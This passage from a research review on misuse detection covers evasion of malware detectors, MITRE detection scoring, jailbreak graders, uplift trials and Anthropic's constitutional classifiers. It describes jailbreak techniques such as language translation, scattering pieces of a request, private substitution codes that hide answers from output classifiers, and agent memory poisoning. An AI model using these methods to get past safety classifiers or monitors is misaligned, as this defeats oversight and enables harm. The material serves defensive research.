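It is less clear which features to hold fixed. When the researchers fixed only the features involving JavaScript, as an expert might have suggested, SL2013's result rose from 87% to 100%, but Hidost's fell from 100% to 53%. They have no general explanation for when a partial list is enough.

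### Why not look only for conserved features?

A detector could look only for the features an attack needs. SL2013 with only its eight conserved features resisted EvadeML on all 100 files, but it performed poorly on ordinary files when it had to keep a low false positive rate.

An even simpler detector, which flags any PDF containing JavaScript, also resisted EvadeML. It flagged 4% of harmless files and missed the 14% of malicious files that didn't use JavaScript. JavaScript is therefore necessary for one family of PDF attacks, but not for all of them. At the same false positive rate, the detector with eight conserved features missed 11% of malicious files.

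The researchers then designed an attack on the conserved features. The PDF standard allows the names of a file's entries to be written in an alternative code. PDF readers can process both forms, but PDFRate-B's feature extractor did not recognize the alternative. When PDFRate-B used only its four conserved features, the attack reduced its detection rate to 0%. The version that used all its features, and had been retrained with those four held fixed, still detected 98%.

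The malicious files still contained everything they needed. The detector failed because it looked for the features in the file's raw text, where an attacker can spell them differently, rather than in how a PDF reader interprets that text. A defender who knows what an attack must keep can still fail to detect it, so it is safer for the detector to use other evidence too. The experiment does not show that the retrained version worked because conserved features were held fixed, since PDFRate-B caught 100% after ordinary feature-space retraining.

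Another attack, Reverse Mimicry, inserts a malicious script into a harmless PDF, on paths too unusual for SL2013 or Hidost to record. It evaded the conserved-only detectors in a substantial share of cases, again because they had no feature for the script.

### Following every route to where they meet

MITRE's Summiting the Pyramid project starts from how a technique works instead of from samples. It turns Bianco's Pyramid of Pain into a scale for rating the individual traces that a detection rule uses. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense combines the easily changed values near the bottom of the pyramid and divides both tools and behaviour in two, which gives five levels:

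1. Values that an intruder can change at will, such as a file's name or hash.
2. Traces of a tool that the intruder brings along.
3. Traces of a tool that was already on the victim's system, which the intruder has less power to modify.
4. Traces that some ways of carrying out the technique cannot avoid.
5. Traces that no way of carrying it out can avoid.

A letter after the number shows whether the record comes from an application (A), the part of the operating system where ordinary programs run (U), or the kernel, the system's core (K). Intruders can sometimes bypass the outer layers by calling the kernel directly. A rule that requires several conditions at once gets the score of its weakest condition, because an intruder who avoids one condition avoids the rule.

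An analyst finds traces at Level 5 by listing the tools that can carry out a technique and working out which Windows functions each one calls, what those functions call in turn, and what changes on the computer as a result. The security company SpecterOps developed this method and called it capability abstraction. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Detection Decomposition Diagram (D3)* gives the example of installing a Windows service, a program that runs in the background. Various tools do this through different functions, but they all change the same part of the registry. The hacking group APT41 has sometimes edited the registry directly, which a rule that detected only the usual tool would have missed.

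The project's fullest example, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Scheduled Task/Job*, begins with a public rule for detecting scheduled tasks. The rule looks for the file name of Windows' own scheduling program together with the command-line option that creates a task. The option is at Level 3, because an intruder cannot easily rewrite a program that comes with Windows. But anyone can copy the program and rename it, so the file name is at Level 1, which puts the whole rule at Level 1.

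The analysts then looked for lower-level traces. Every method of creating a task produces a file in a particular folder, and a rule that looks for that file scores 5U. Every method also leaves a registry entry, and a rule based on that entry scores 5K because the kernel can report it. The registry rule has to cover new, changed and renamed entries, or an intruder could avoid it by editing an old one.

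However, the registry rule, which has the highest score, flags every legitimate task and also reacts to unrelated changes in the same part of the registry. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *How to Build a Robust Detection* instead recommends a rule based on an event that Windows logs when someone creates a task through the graphical scheduler, the usual command or PowerShell, Windows' language for automating administration. This rule scores only 4A because Windows does not log the event if an intruder writes the task straight into the registry. The guide accepts this blind spot in return for fewer false alarms.

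Excluding known harmless tasks reduces false alarms further. It is safer to exclude tasks by the program they start than by name, because an intruder can give a task any name, while Windows uses the program information to run the task. The example excludes a single Adobe program, in a folder that an intruder cannot modify without elevated permissions.

This kind of compromise can weaken a rule more. Windows holds login credentials in the memory of a process called LSASS. Every method of stealing them that the project examined accesses that process, but so does a lot of legitimate software. The rule reached Level 4 when it was restricted to the kinds of access that thieves typically request, then fell to Level 3 when it also excluded certain trusted accounts, which an intruder might take over. Where traces cannot reveal intent at all, *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar,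 2025) relies on context, such as who acted and when.

Tracing the mechanism, unlike deleting objects from samples, can show that a feature is necessary even for tools that nobody has written yet. A registry entry is such a feature if Windows will not run a task without it. But the analysts have to be right about Windows, and they can overlook another way to run the task. The project also assumes that intruders do not tamper with the logs.

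*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes a catalogue of the known distinct ways to carry out each attack technique, which it calls "implementations". A language model helped compile the catalogue from MITRE's records of real attacks and a public collection of test attacks. If a technique has eight known implementations and a defender's rules detect two, the coverage is 2/8. This is more informative than marking the technique as covered, but an unknown ninth implementation would not change the score.

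### What a test for language models needs

Language model misuse has no single component equivalent to the Windows registry, so tracing the mechanism is difficult. The experimental method is easier to adapt. It requires a way to vary the attack, a check that each variant is still harmful, and a detector reading for each variant. A single variant that is still harmful without a feature shows that the feature isn't necessary. A variant that is no longer harmful provides no evidence about this, even if the detector finds nothing suspicious in it.

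If no counterexample turns up, the evidence that the feature is necessary is only statistical. If n independently generated variants all remain harmful and all show the feature, then with 95% confidence, at most about 3/n of the variants from the same source lack it. For 300 variants, that is 1%. An attacker can use a different source, so the range of variations matters more than their number.

The closest existing work tests language models as malware detectors. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) compared how Meta's Llama 3.1 and Foundation-Sec, a version of the same model with further training in cybersecurity, classified PowerShell scripts as malicious or harmless. Fetterman took malicious scripts that the model classified correctly and rewrote particular commands, for example by abbreviating them or changing their capitalisation. Software or a person checked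 that each new script was still valid, and further checks confirmed that it kept the web addresses, file paths and other details on which its behaviour depended. These checks are weaker than running the script, but they allow a direct comparison between two versions that should do the same thing.

Foundation-Sec classified the original scripts better than Llama did, but it missed variants of several kinds, all of which Llama caught. The extra training had apparently made Foundation-Sec rely on the usual spelling of certain commands, which an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal.

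Fetterman also found a way to predict one of these weaknesses without making any variants. Removing a common download command from malicious scripts made Llama less confident that they were malicious, as expected, but made Foundation-Sec more confident. Foundation-Sec then missed scripts that used an abbreviation of that command. This method resembles the deletion test for PDFs, but it tests what the detector relies on rather than what the attack needs.

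*PromptSleuth* (2025) gives a similar warning about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. A specially trained detector correctly classified every example in the original dataset, but missed 85 of 100 attacks that kept the same task structure with different content.

Varying a request for harmful help is harder, because a change of wording can also change what the person is asking for. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) generates variants of 97 harmful prompts using rules meant to preserve their intent, then filters them with four automatic checks. To remove garbled text, one check rejects any variant whose wording is more than twice as surprising as the original's, as measured by a small language model. These checks cover only the request, and a faithful variant may still lead the model to give a useless answer.

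*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) varies the framing of harmful and harmless requests while keeping each request's goal fixed. One harmless example wraps a request for advice on protecting one's own work from piracy in a story about a film script. The harmless requests are a useful control. If a detector reacts to them as strongly as to harmful requests in the same framing, it has learned to recognise the framing rather than the goal.

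AI agents, which use tools and take actions, are easier to test because researchers can check a log to see whether the harmful action took place. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) studies attacks that plant false information in an agent's memory so that it later sends out private data. In the successful attacks, the agent typically looked up a stored fact before sending an email. A rule that checked only for this sequence almost perfectly separated successful attacks from failed ones, but it could not separate attacks from harmless use, because agents also look things up before writing ordinary emails. A test for necessity therefore needs to include harmless use as well as failed attacks.

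Researchers have no equivalent of a sandbox for written answers, but they can have experts or another model grade an answer against a rubric, a list of what a usable answer must contain. They should not rely on a detector's score alone to measure harm. *D-Judge* (2026) found that rewording moderately harmful answers without changing their meaning could raise or lower the probability of harm given by Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. A grader that is similarly sensitive to wording may judge that an answer has become harmless when only the phrasing has changed. Researchers would then discard a counterexample and mistake a surface feature for a necessary one.

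## What must a model's answer contain for misuse to succeed?

Anyone who grades answers for harm has to decide what a harmful answer contains. Many early jailbreak papers counted an attack as a success if the answer contained no typical refusal phrases. This is a very low standard, because it shows only that the model complied, and an attacker needs more than compliance.

### Compliance is not success

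In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a jailbreak that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. Its inventors had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 and printed the opening of what looked like bomb-making instructions. Souly and colleagues read the full answers and found them mostly empty or incoherent, with nothing anyone could act on.

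They proposed a grader, StrongREJECT, that measures how useful an answer is. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. Both ratings run from 1 to 5 and are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 5 for being specific and 3 for being convincing scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

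To test the StrongREJECT grader, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers obtained with 17 jailbreak methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overestimated harm by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. The search also ranked the methods in roughly the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT. Part of the reason is that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable as well as more willing to answer.

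Searching for refusal phrases can still overcount successful misuse. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 requests into little-used languages and gave them to three small open models. A search for refusal phrases counted 144 of the 150 cases as successes, while a grader following StrongREJECT's instructions counted 4. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers merely translated the request back into English.

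StrongREJECT comes much closer to measuring a payload, but it scores how convincing an answer is rather than whether it is correct, so a detailed, confident and wrong answer can score close to 1. Souly and colleagues made errors easier to spot by choosing questions with verifiable answers, which a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. Even a perfect score on these questions therefore represents very little uplift for anyone with internet access and an hour to spare.

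### Grading against an unguarded model

Anthropic wanted to know whether a jailbreak could extract the detailed help a non-expert would need for a chemical or biological weapon. Sharma and colleagues start with a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to help with any request, and have it answer each test question several times. Another model lists the key information in each answer, leaving out general knowledge and anything already in the question. It then merges the lists into a rubric for that question, keeping the points that appear in most of them. A grader counts how many rubric points a jailbroken answer covers and compares the count with the helpful-only model's average.

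For one question, the rubric had 12 points and the helpful-only model covered 9.2 on average. An answer counted as harmful if it covered at least half that average, which meant 5 points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold in Anthropic's later tests with eight questions. The threshold is a convention and isn't based on how much an attacker needs.

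The rubric weights every point equally, so it can misgrade answers when a single detail is decisive. If an attacker already knows 10 of the 12 points from textbooks and is stuck on one of the other two, an answer that supplies only that point scores 1 out of 12 and is graded harmless. Another answer may be graded harmful because it covers half the points, even though it leaves out the decisive step.

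The rubric can also reward plausible errors, because it comes from a model's answers and not from an expert. If the helpful-only model makes the same mistake in most of its answers, the mistake becomes a point on the rubric, and a jailbroken answer earns credit for repeating it.

Attackers also found that they could score points without getting the harmful information. In Anthropic's bounty programme, which paid outsiders to break the safeguards, one submission earned 8 of the 12 points with an answer that never mentioned the toxin. The answer described a harmless process that shared much of the same laboratory vocabulary. Sharma and colleagues examined such answers by hand and judged them much less useful than their scores suggested. In later automated tests, they added a final check that the answer addressed the original question.

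An inflated score only makes a safeguard look worse than it is. The missing detail is more serious because it is a counterexample to the claim that every successful attack must cover half the rubric. That claim is more plausible if the goal is to take a novice through an entire process with only the model's help.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation for a process in which every step must succeed. They assume that a novice has a 95% chance of completing a step if the answer is as detailed as the helpful-only model's, and a 50% chance if it has half the detail. Their most successful attacker got full detail on 60% of the questions, and they generously assume half the detail on the rest. The average chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over ten steps, the chance of success is about 7%, compared with 60% for someone using the helpful-only model. Over 50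 steps, it is about two in a million, compared with 8%.

They present this as an illustration and acknowledge that real novices can recover from errors. If a novice can tell when a step has failed and gets a second, independent attempt, the chance of success at each step rises from 0.77 to 1 − 0.23², or about 0.95. Over 50 steps, the unguarded model's advantage then falls from a factor of about 36,000 to about 13. Incomplete answers therefore protect best where failures are expensive or hard to notice.

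### Help that the attacker could get elsewhere

If an attacker could find the same instructions with a search engine, the model's answer provides almost no uplift. Blocking it inconveniences honest users without hindering the attacker.

The same applies if an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, would give an equally good answer. That model's refusals are a weak barrier because people can train them away. The models Souly and colleagues tested included Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral with its refusals trained away.

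Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the risk of the company's open-weight model Beam as "Limited" if the model does not materially help attackers more than comparable open models do. Beam scored 48.5% on a molecular biology test, placing eighth of 13 models. The best, Kimi K3, scored 59.3%. According to SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that reported the human results, a score of 33% is better than the median expert's. Reflection AI points out that such a test does not show whether a model would improve anyone's work in a laboratory.

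With this kind of comparison, the threshold rises whenever someone releases a better open model. This is reasonable for a single decision, because a developer achieves nothing by withholding what everyone already has. But if each developer compares its model only with previous ones, ten releases can each add a little and be rated "Limited", yet together add a lot. A second comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, would show the total.

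Uplift also depends on who reads the answer and what else they could have consulted, so no classifier can determine it from the text alone. The same paragraph may help a student but add nothing to what a virologist knows. Designers therefore have to estimate uplift in advance and turn the estimate into rules about content. For example, the rules that Sharma and colleagues wrote for chemistry permit explanations at high-school level and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.

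### Trials with novices

The best way to estimate uplift is to give some people a model, withhold it from others and compare the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

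Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but there were so few successes that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

On the individual tasks, people with models did better on four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded compared with 55.3% of people without models, though this fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as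 their most helpful resource.

The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices a range of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had used the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The study was only partly randomised, since ten participants alternated between the two conditions, and everyone knew which condition they were in. These flaws seem unlikely to account for a fourfold difference.

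*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies, which had also disagreed. A 2024 randomised exercise with 15 teams found no significant uplift, while a later trial by Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that models help more with digital analysis than with physical work, which may explain the gap between screen and laboratory. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot easily get from text. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another reason when they re-examined the records of the laboratory trial. One task required participants to choose which pieces of DNA to join before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis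 counted 56 people with models as having ordered the right pieces, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made it look as if the others had failed at the physical work.

Many of the 56, however, had ordered several pieces, including wrong ones. According to their notebooks, 27 people used the wrong combination in their last attempt and another 4 used an unsuitable method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and the 12 successes are 41% of those 29 and 21% of all 56. The models often gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also warn against relying on inexperience as protection, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

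The reanalysis shows how much can depend on one correct detail. The wrong answers would probably have earned a good deal of credit under a rubric, since they were specific and used the right vocabulary. In the computer-based study, people without models did far worse than those with them, despite having the whole internet and plenty of time. Novices may be unable to find, understand and apply public information, so a safeguard rule that permits everything on the internet will permit some uplift.

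Neither trial varied how much detail the models gave, so neither supports a threshold of one half or any other figure. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, GovAI's commentary on the laboratory trial, adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect.

### When the payload is an action

An agent can do harm without writing anything harmful for a person to read. The payload may be an action, such as deleting a company's backups or sending its files to a stranger. This makes the defender's job easier in one respect, because a software tool accepts only commands in its own format, much as a vulnerable server accepted only certain bytes from a worm. However indirectly the attacker phrases the request, the agent must eventually issue a command that works, so the command is a necessary feature at the point where the tool receives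 it. The attacker can make the command harder to recognise by having the agent write a program that contains it, but the action still takes place when the program runs.

Administrators delete backups too, so a monitor can't tell from the command alone whether the user had the right to order the deletion. When Reflection AI trained Beam to refuse harmful agent tasks, it gave the grading model both the earlier conversation and the unsafe action to look for. A monitor in everyday use isn't given the unsafe action, so it has to infer which action is unsafe from the conversation and any information it has about the user's permissions.

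### When defenders need the same code

A program that exploits a software flaw is a clear example of a payload. Anyone trying to get such a program from a model needs the model's output to contain it, perhaps disguised or split into several parts. But a security tester may need the same program to prove to a software company that the flaw is real, or to check that a repair works, so its presence in the output is almost no evidence of an attack.

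Some additions are more suspicious, such as code that spreads by itself or hides from security software. Testers who simulate a full attack may also need these, and attackers can often get them elsewhere. A provider that wants to help testers but not attackers has to consider who is asking, which is why there are programmes that give vetted users more access.

### When the harm lies in the recipient

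Persuasion and fraud leave even less evidence of misuse in the output. One request that Nguyen and colleagues used was for a letter to a person's employer making false accusations. Every sentence in a good answer might also fit in a genuine complaint. The letter is harmful because the accusations are false, and a classifier cannot detect that from the letter. Likewise, a message in which a grandson urgently asks for money is fraud only if somebody else sent it.

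A dishonest letter, like spam, succeeds only if the recipient can understand it and act on it, but the same is true of an honest letter. A StrongREJECT score doesn't help tell the two apart either, because it would mainly measure how well the model writes.

A model gives a fraudster little uplift by writing a single letter, since most people can write one themselves. It helps more by writing thousands of messages, in languages the fraudster does not speak, and by keeping up conversations with many victims at once. If fraud still has a necessary feature, it is more likely to be in the pattern of an account's activity than in any one answer. This applies only to large-scale fraud, because a person who wants to deceive one relative does not need many messages and usually does not need a model.

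### Training a model to judge its answer

OpenAI previously trained its models mainly to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. This works badly when the same question could come from a student or an attacker, because the model has to guess the person's intent and then gives either a full answer or none. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completions, a training method based on the idea that harm lies in the answer, and used it to train GPT-5. The model tries to be as helpful as it can within limits on what the answer may contain. If asked about a dangerous reaction, for example, it might explain the general principle but leave out the quantities.

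In training, each answer receives a score for helpfulness, h, and one for safety, s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

A complete set of dangerous instructions gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because it helps nobody. The model gets more by explaining why it can't give the details and offering something safe instead.

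OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and ran a controlled comparison of refusal training and safe-completions. In both cases, safe-completions made the model more helpful and safer, especially on questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The remaining mistakes were less severe, which is what one would expect if the method works as intended. A model that relies on the user's intent may reveal all the dangerous details if it misjudges that intent, whereas safe-completions reward the model for withholding them from everyone. The method still depends on the safety scorer. If the scorer overlooks a decisive detail, it will reward the model for including it.

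Reflection AI took a different approach from OpenAI with Beam, labelling each training request as harmful or harmless in advance. The model passed if it answered the harmless requests and refused or redirected the harmful ones, which outnumbered them five to one. During this stage of training, Beam's performance on harmful requests improved by 8.3%, but its rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later stage reversed part of the gain and most of the loss. The released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. The large share of harmful requests may explain the trade-off as well as the scoring rule does, so this is only weak evidence for OpenAI's approach. The two approaches have opposite weaknesses in the case of the letter to the employer. A model that judges the request can refuse if the user admits that the accusations are false,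 but a model that judges only the letter can't tell that they are.

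## Is the harm easier to see in the request, the answer or both together?

The request may reveal more than the answer in the case of the letter to the employer. The answer usually reveals more when an attacker wants instructions for making a toxin, because the attacker can word the request innocently but still needs the instructions. A provider can therefore put a detector in several places. An input classifier reads only what the user sends, an output classifier reads only what the model writes, and an exchange classifier reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

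### What each side offers

An input classifier checks a request before the model writes anything, so blocking the request prevents a harmful answer and saves the provider the cost of generating one. The classifier can also use evidence that may never appear in the answer, such as a stated purpose. But it has a lot of text to process. In 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Sharma and colleagues found that inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs about 600.

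The bigger difficulty is that attackers can word the same request in many ways. One remedy is to look for the purpose behind the wording. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) trained models to write down the user's intent before answering. The training data included 100 disguised harmful requests, each with its hidden intent and a safe reply, and a larger number of harmless requests in the same format.

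The training made attacks less successful. In one attack, a second model keeps rewriting a request until it works. The attack's success rate fell from 88% to 19% against a small Llama model, and from 98% to 40% against GPT-4.1 mini. In the worst case, an attack that was allowed 200 attempts still succeeded on 49% of requests to a small Qwen model, down from 99%. Instructing that model to analyse the user's intent, without the training, left the rate at 92%. So a model can learn to recognise many disguised requests, but a persistent attacker can still find some that it misreads.

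Answers are harder to disguise than requests, because a useful answer has to contain the payload. Sharma and colleagues found some evidence that this makes output classifiers more robust. Their output classifiers did better on jailbreaks with disguises missing from the training data than on familiar kinds, probably because a new disguise changes the request but leaves the answer looking much like other harmful answers. They also suggest that the unfamiliar disguises tended to lower the quality of the model's answers, and that poor answers may look more suspicious. If so, an attacker could avoid this problem by finding a new disguise that doesn't make the answers worse.

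### Judging an unfinished answer

Chat services show an answer as the model writes it, which is called streaming. An output classifier has to judge a prefix, the part written so far, because the user would see the whole answer before a check at the end. The prefix may not contain the harmful content yet.

This makes training awkward. Each training example has one label for the whole answer, harmful or harmless, but two answers can share an opening before only one turns harmful. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a classifier that learns to predict the label at every token will estimate around a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful.

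Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to estimate, after each token, the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. Let s₁, s₂, … be its raw estimates. The probability used in training after t tokens is

pₜ = (1 − ω) sₜ + ω max(s₁, …, sₜ)

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises to 1 over the first three quarters of training. At 0, every token contributes its own correction, which keeps learning stable. At 1, only the highest estimate so far counts, so p can't fall. This matches how the classifier is used, because the service stops the answer once an estimate crosses the threshold, and later tokens can't reverse that decision.

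To check whether the classifier stopped answers soon enough, the team cut each blocked answer at the point where the user would have stopped seeing it. Of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 117 (1.17%) produced a fragment that already contained harmful information. In a separate test with human attackers, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. One participant's attack looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found the error.

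With agents, the harm can take much longer to appear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a test in which the model tried to build exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

In January 2025, Anthropic published Constitutional Classifiers, a system with an input classifier and an output classifier. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what content to block and what to allow. To turn the rules into training data, Sharma and colleagues had a helpful-only model write requests covering all the categories, then write harmful and harmless answers to them. They removed accidental refusals, which would have trained the classifiers incorrectly.

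Next, the team made more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, alone and in combination. Another model invented new attacks. The team also added ordinary, harmless conversations written by contractors, so the classifiers would learn what not to block. When a new danger comes up, the developer can change the rules and generate new data without first collecting real attacks.

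The output classifier was meant to catch the payload, and the input classifier was partly meant to protect the output classifier. Anthropic trained the input classifier to block any attempt to agree on a code with the model, or otherwise to make the answer unintelligible to someone who had not read the prompt. Anthropic had therefore foreseen that attackers would try to hide the payload from the output classifier.

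Anthropic tested a prototype in a bounty programme run with the security company HackerOne. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took part actively, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants knew how the system was built and were told which of their answers had passed, information that real attackers would not have. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to jailbreak the prototype (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

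None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, as measured by a rubric. Nine answered more than six at that level. At full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six by combining several attacks. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question at half detail, but only four answered the hardest, so a test with different questions could have given quite different results.

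Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the participants' prompts to see what each layer contributed. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against the helpful-only model and 14% against a model trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier too cut it to 0.5%. Because the input classifier had already stopped most of the attacks, the output classifier's smaller gain doesn't show that it was weaker. The helpful-only model's rate was probably so low because many participants had changed the meaning of the question to get past the safeguards.

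The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai's traffic, so the team built a more practical version for chemical weapons, using smaller classifiers, many more rules about harmless content and new thresholds. This version cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000.

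The favourable results are impressive, but they come from different systems. The classifiers that withstood thousands of hours of human attack were too impractical to use. Other classifiers were usable but had been tested only against automated attacks.

### An answer that needs its question

Cunningham and colleagues describe two weaknesses that people found when they later attacked a usable system of this design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a large amount of harmless material, such as a long program, and has the model reassemble them. No single passage looks harmful to the input classifier. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by replacing the names of sensitive chemicals with innocent words. An attacker can combine the two to hide the request from the input classifier and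 the answer from the output classifier.

Some disguises only make the harmful content in an answer harder to read. If the model answers in French or in a standard computer encoding, anyone who recognises the language or encoding can recover the content from the answer alone, so a better output classifier could find it.

With a private code, however, the answer alone may not show the harm. Suppose the prompt sets out a list of substitutions, and the model's answer reads like a recipe. The attacker can use the list to turn the recipe back into dangerous instructions, but the same text could be a real recipe in another conversation. An output classifier receives identical text in both cases, so it has to flag both or neither. More training cannot help, because the information that distinguishes the two cases isn't in the answer.

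This is a counterexample to the idea that a successful attack must show its payload in the model's answer. Under the earlier definition, the feature is not necessary if the point of observation, O, is the answer alone, but it can become necessary again if O also includes the prompt. The model can't apply the code without the list of substitutions, so that list must be somewhere in what it has read. Spam filters faced the same problem when spammers moved the sales pitch to a linked web page, and Graham's solution was to have the filter follow the link.

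Even the whole exchange may not reveal the harm if the attacker never tells the model what the code means. An attacker might ask a harmless question whose answer also solves a harmful problem, and make the connection in private. This is hard with a question about a particular toxin, because the attacker has to tell the model which toxin to describe. It is easier with software, where the same few lines can be used in a backup program or in ransomware.

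### Reading the exchange

The exchange classifier replaces the input classifier. Like the input classifier, it reads the prompt first, but it then keeps reading the answer in small batches as the model writes it, with the whole conversation as context. Cunningham and colleagues did not have to train it specially, because their input classifier already worked well in this role.

A classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together should help against two kinds of attack. If an answer uses substitute words, the classifier also has the prompt that defined them. If the prompt scatters a request in pieces, the model often has to reassemble them when it starts to answer, and the result tends to look like the ciphers the classifier has learned to block.

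To compare the designs, Anthropic again paid people to attack them, this time with eight questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The system with separate classifiers had 13 of these in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the attackers' estimates. One attack on the exchange classifier also worked on all eight but took 100 hours.

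The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because a larger model had to read the answers too. Anthropic reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a small classifier reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. Only the larger one can cause a refusal, so it is acceptable for the small one to raise many false alarms. In the first version, the small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The total was therefore 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43% of the cost of using the large classifier on everything. Newer models and more efficient software reduced the cost further.

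A cascade can't catch an attack that its first stage misses. If the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second blocks 95% of those, the system blocks about 93%. The first stage therefore needs to look for a feature that nearly every attack has, even if much harmless traffic has it too, and the second stage has to separate the attacks from the harmless traffic.

The first stage of Anthropic's production version is a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations instead of its text. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced those activations. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both stages, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the Haiku classifier.

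| System | Queries by attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Relative computing cost | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

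The numbers of vulnerabilities are small. Even if the exchange classifier were no better than separate classifiers, it would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time, given its share of the queries. The evidence is stronger when the three systems that read the whole exchange are pooled. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, and a result that favourable would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

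The systems also guarded different Claude models in the tests, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. For the cascade and the production system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and showed participants sample questions with their rubrics. The higher reward and the samples should have helped the attackers, so they probably don't explain these two systems' better results.

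No one in the bounty programme found an attack on the cascade that got answers to all eight questions. But according to a footnote, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results are therefore better evidence of what capable outsiders can do in some tens of hours than of what a well-equipped team can do. About 1,736 hours of attacks on the production system turned up one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find and did not cover all eight questions.

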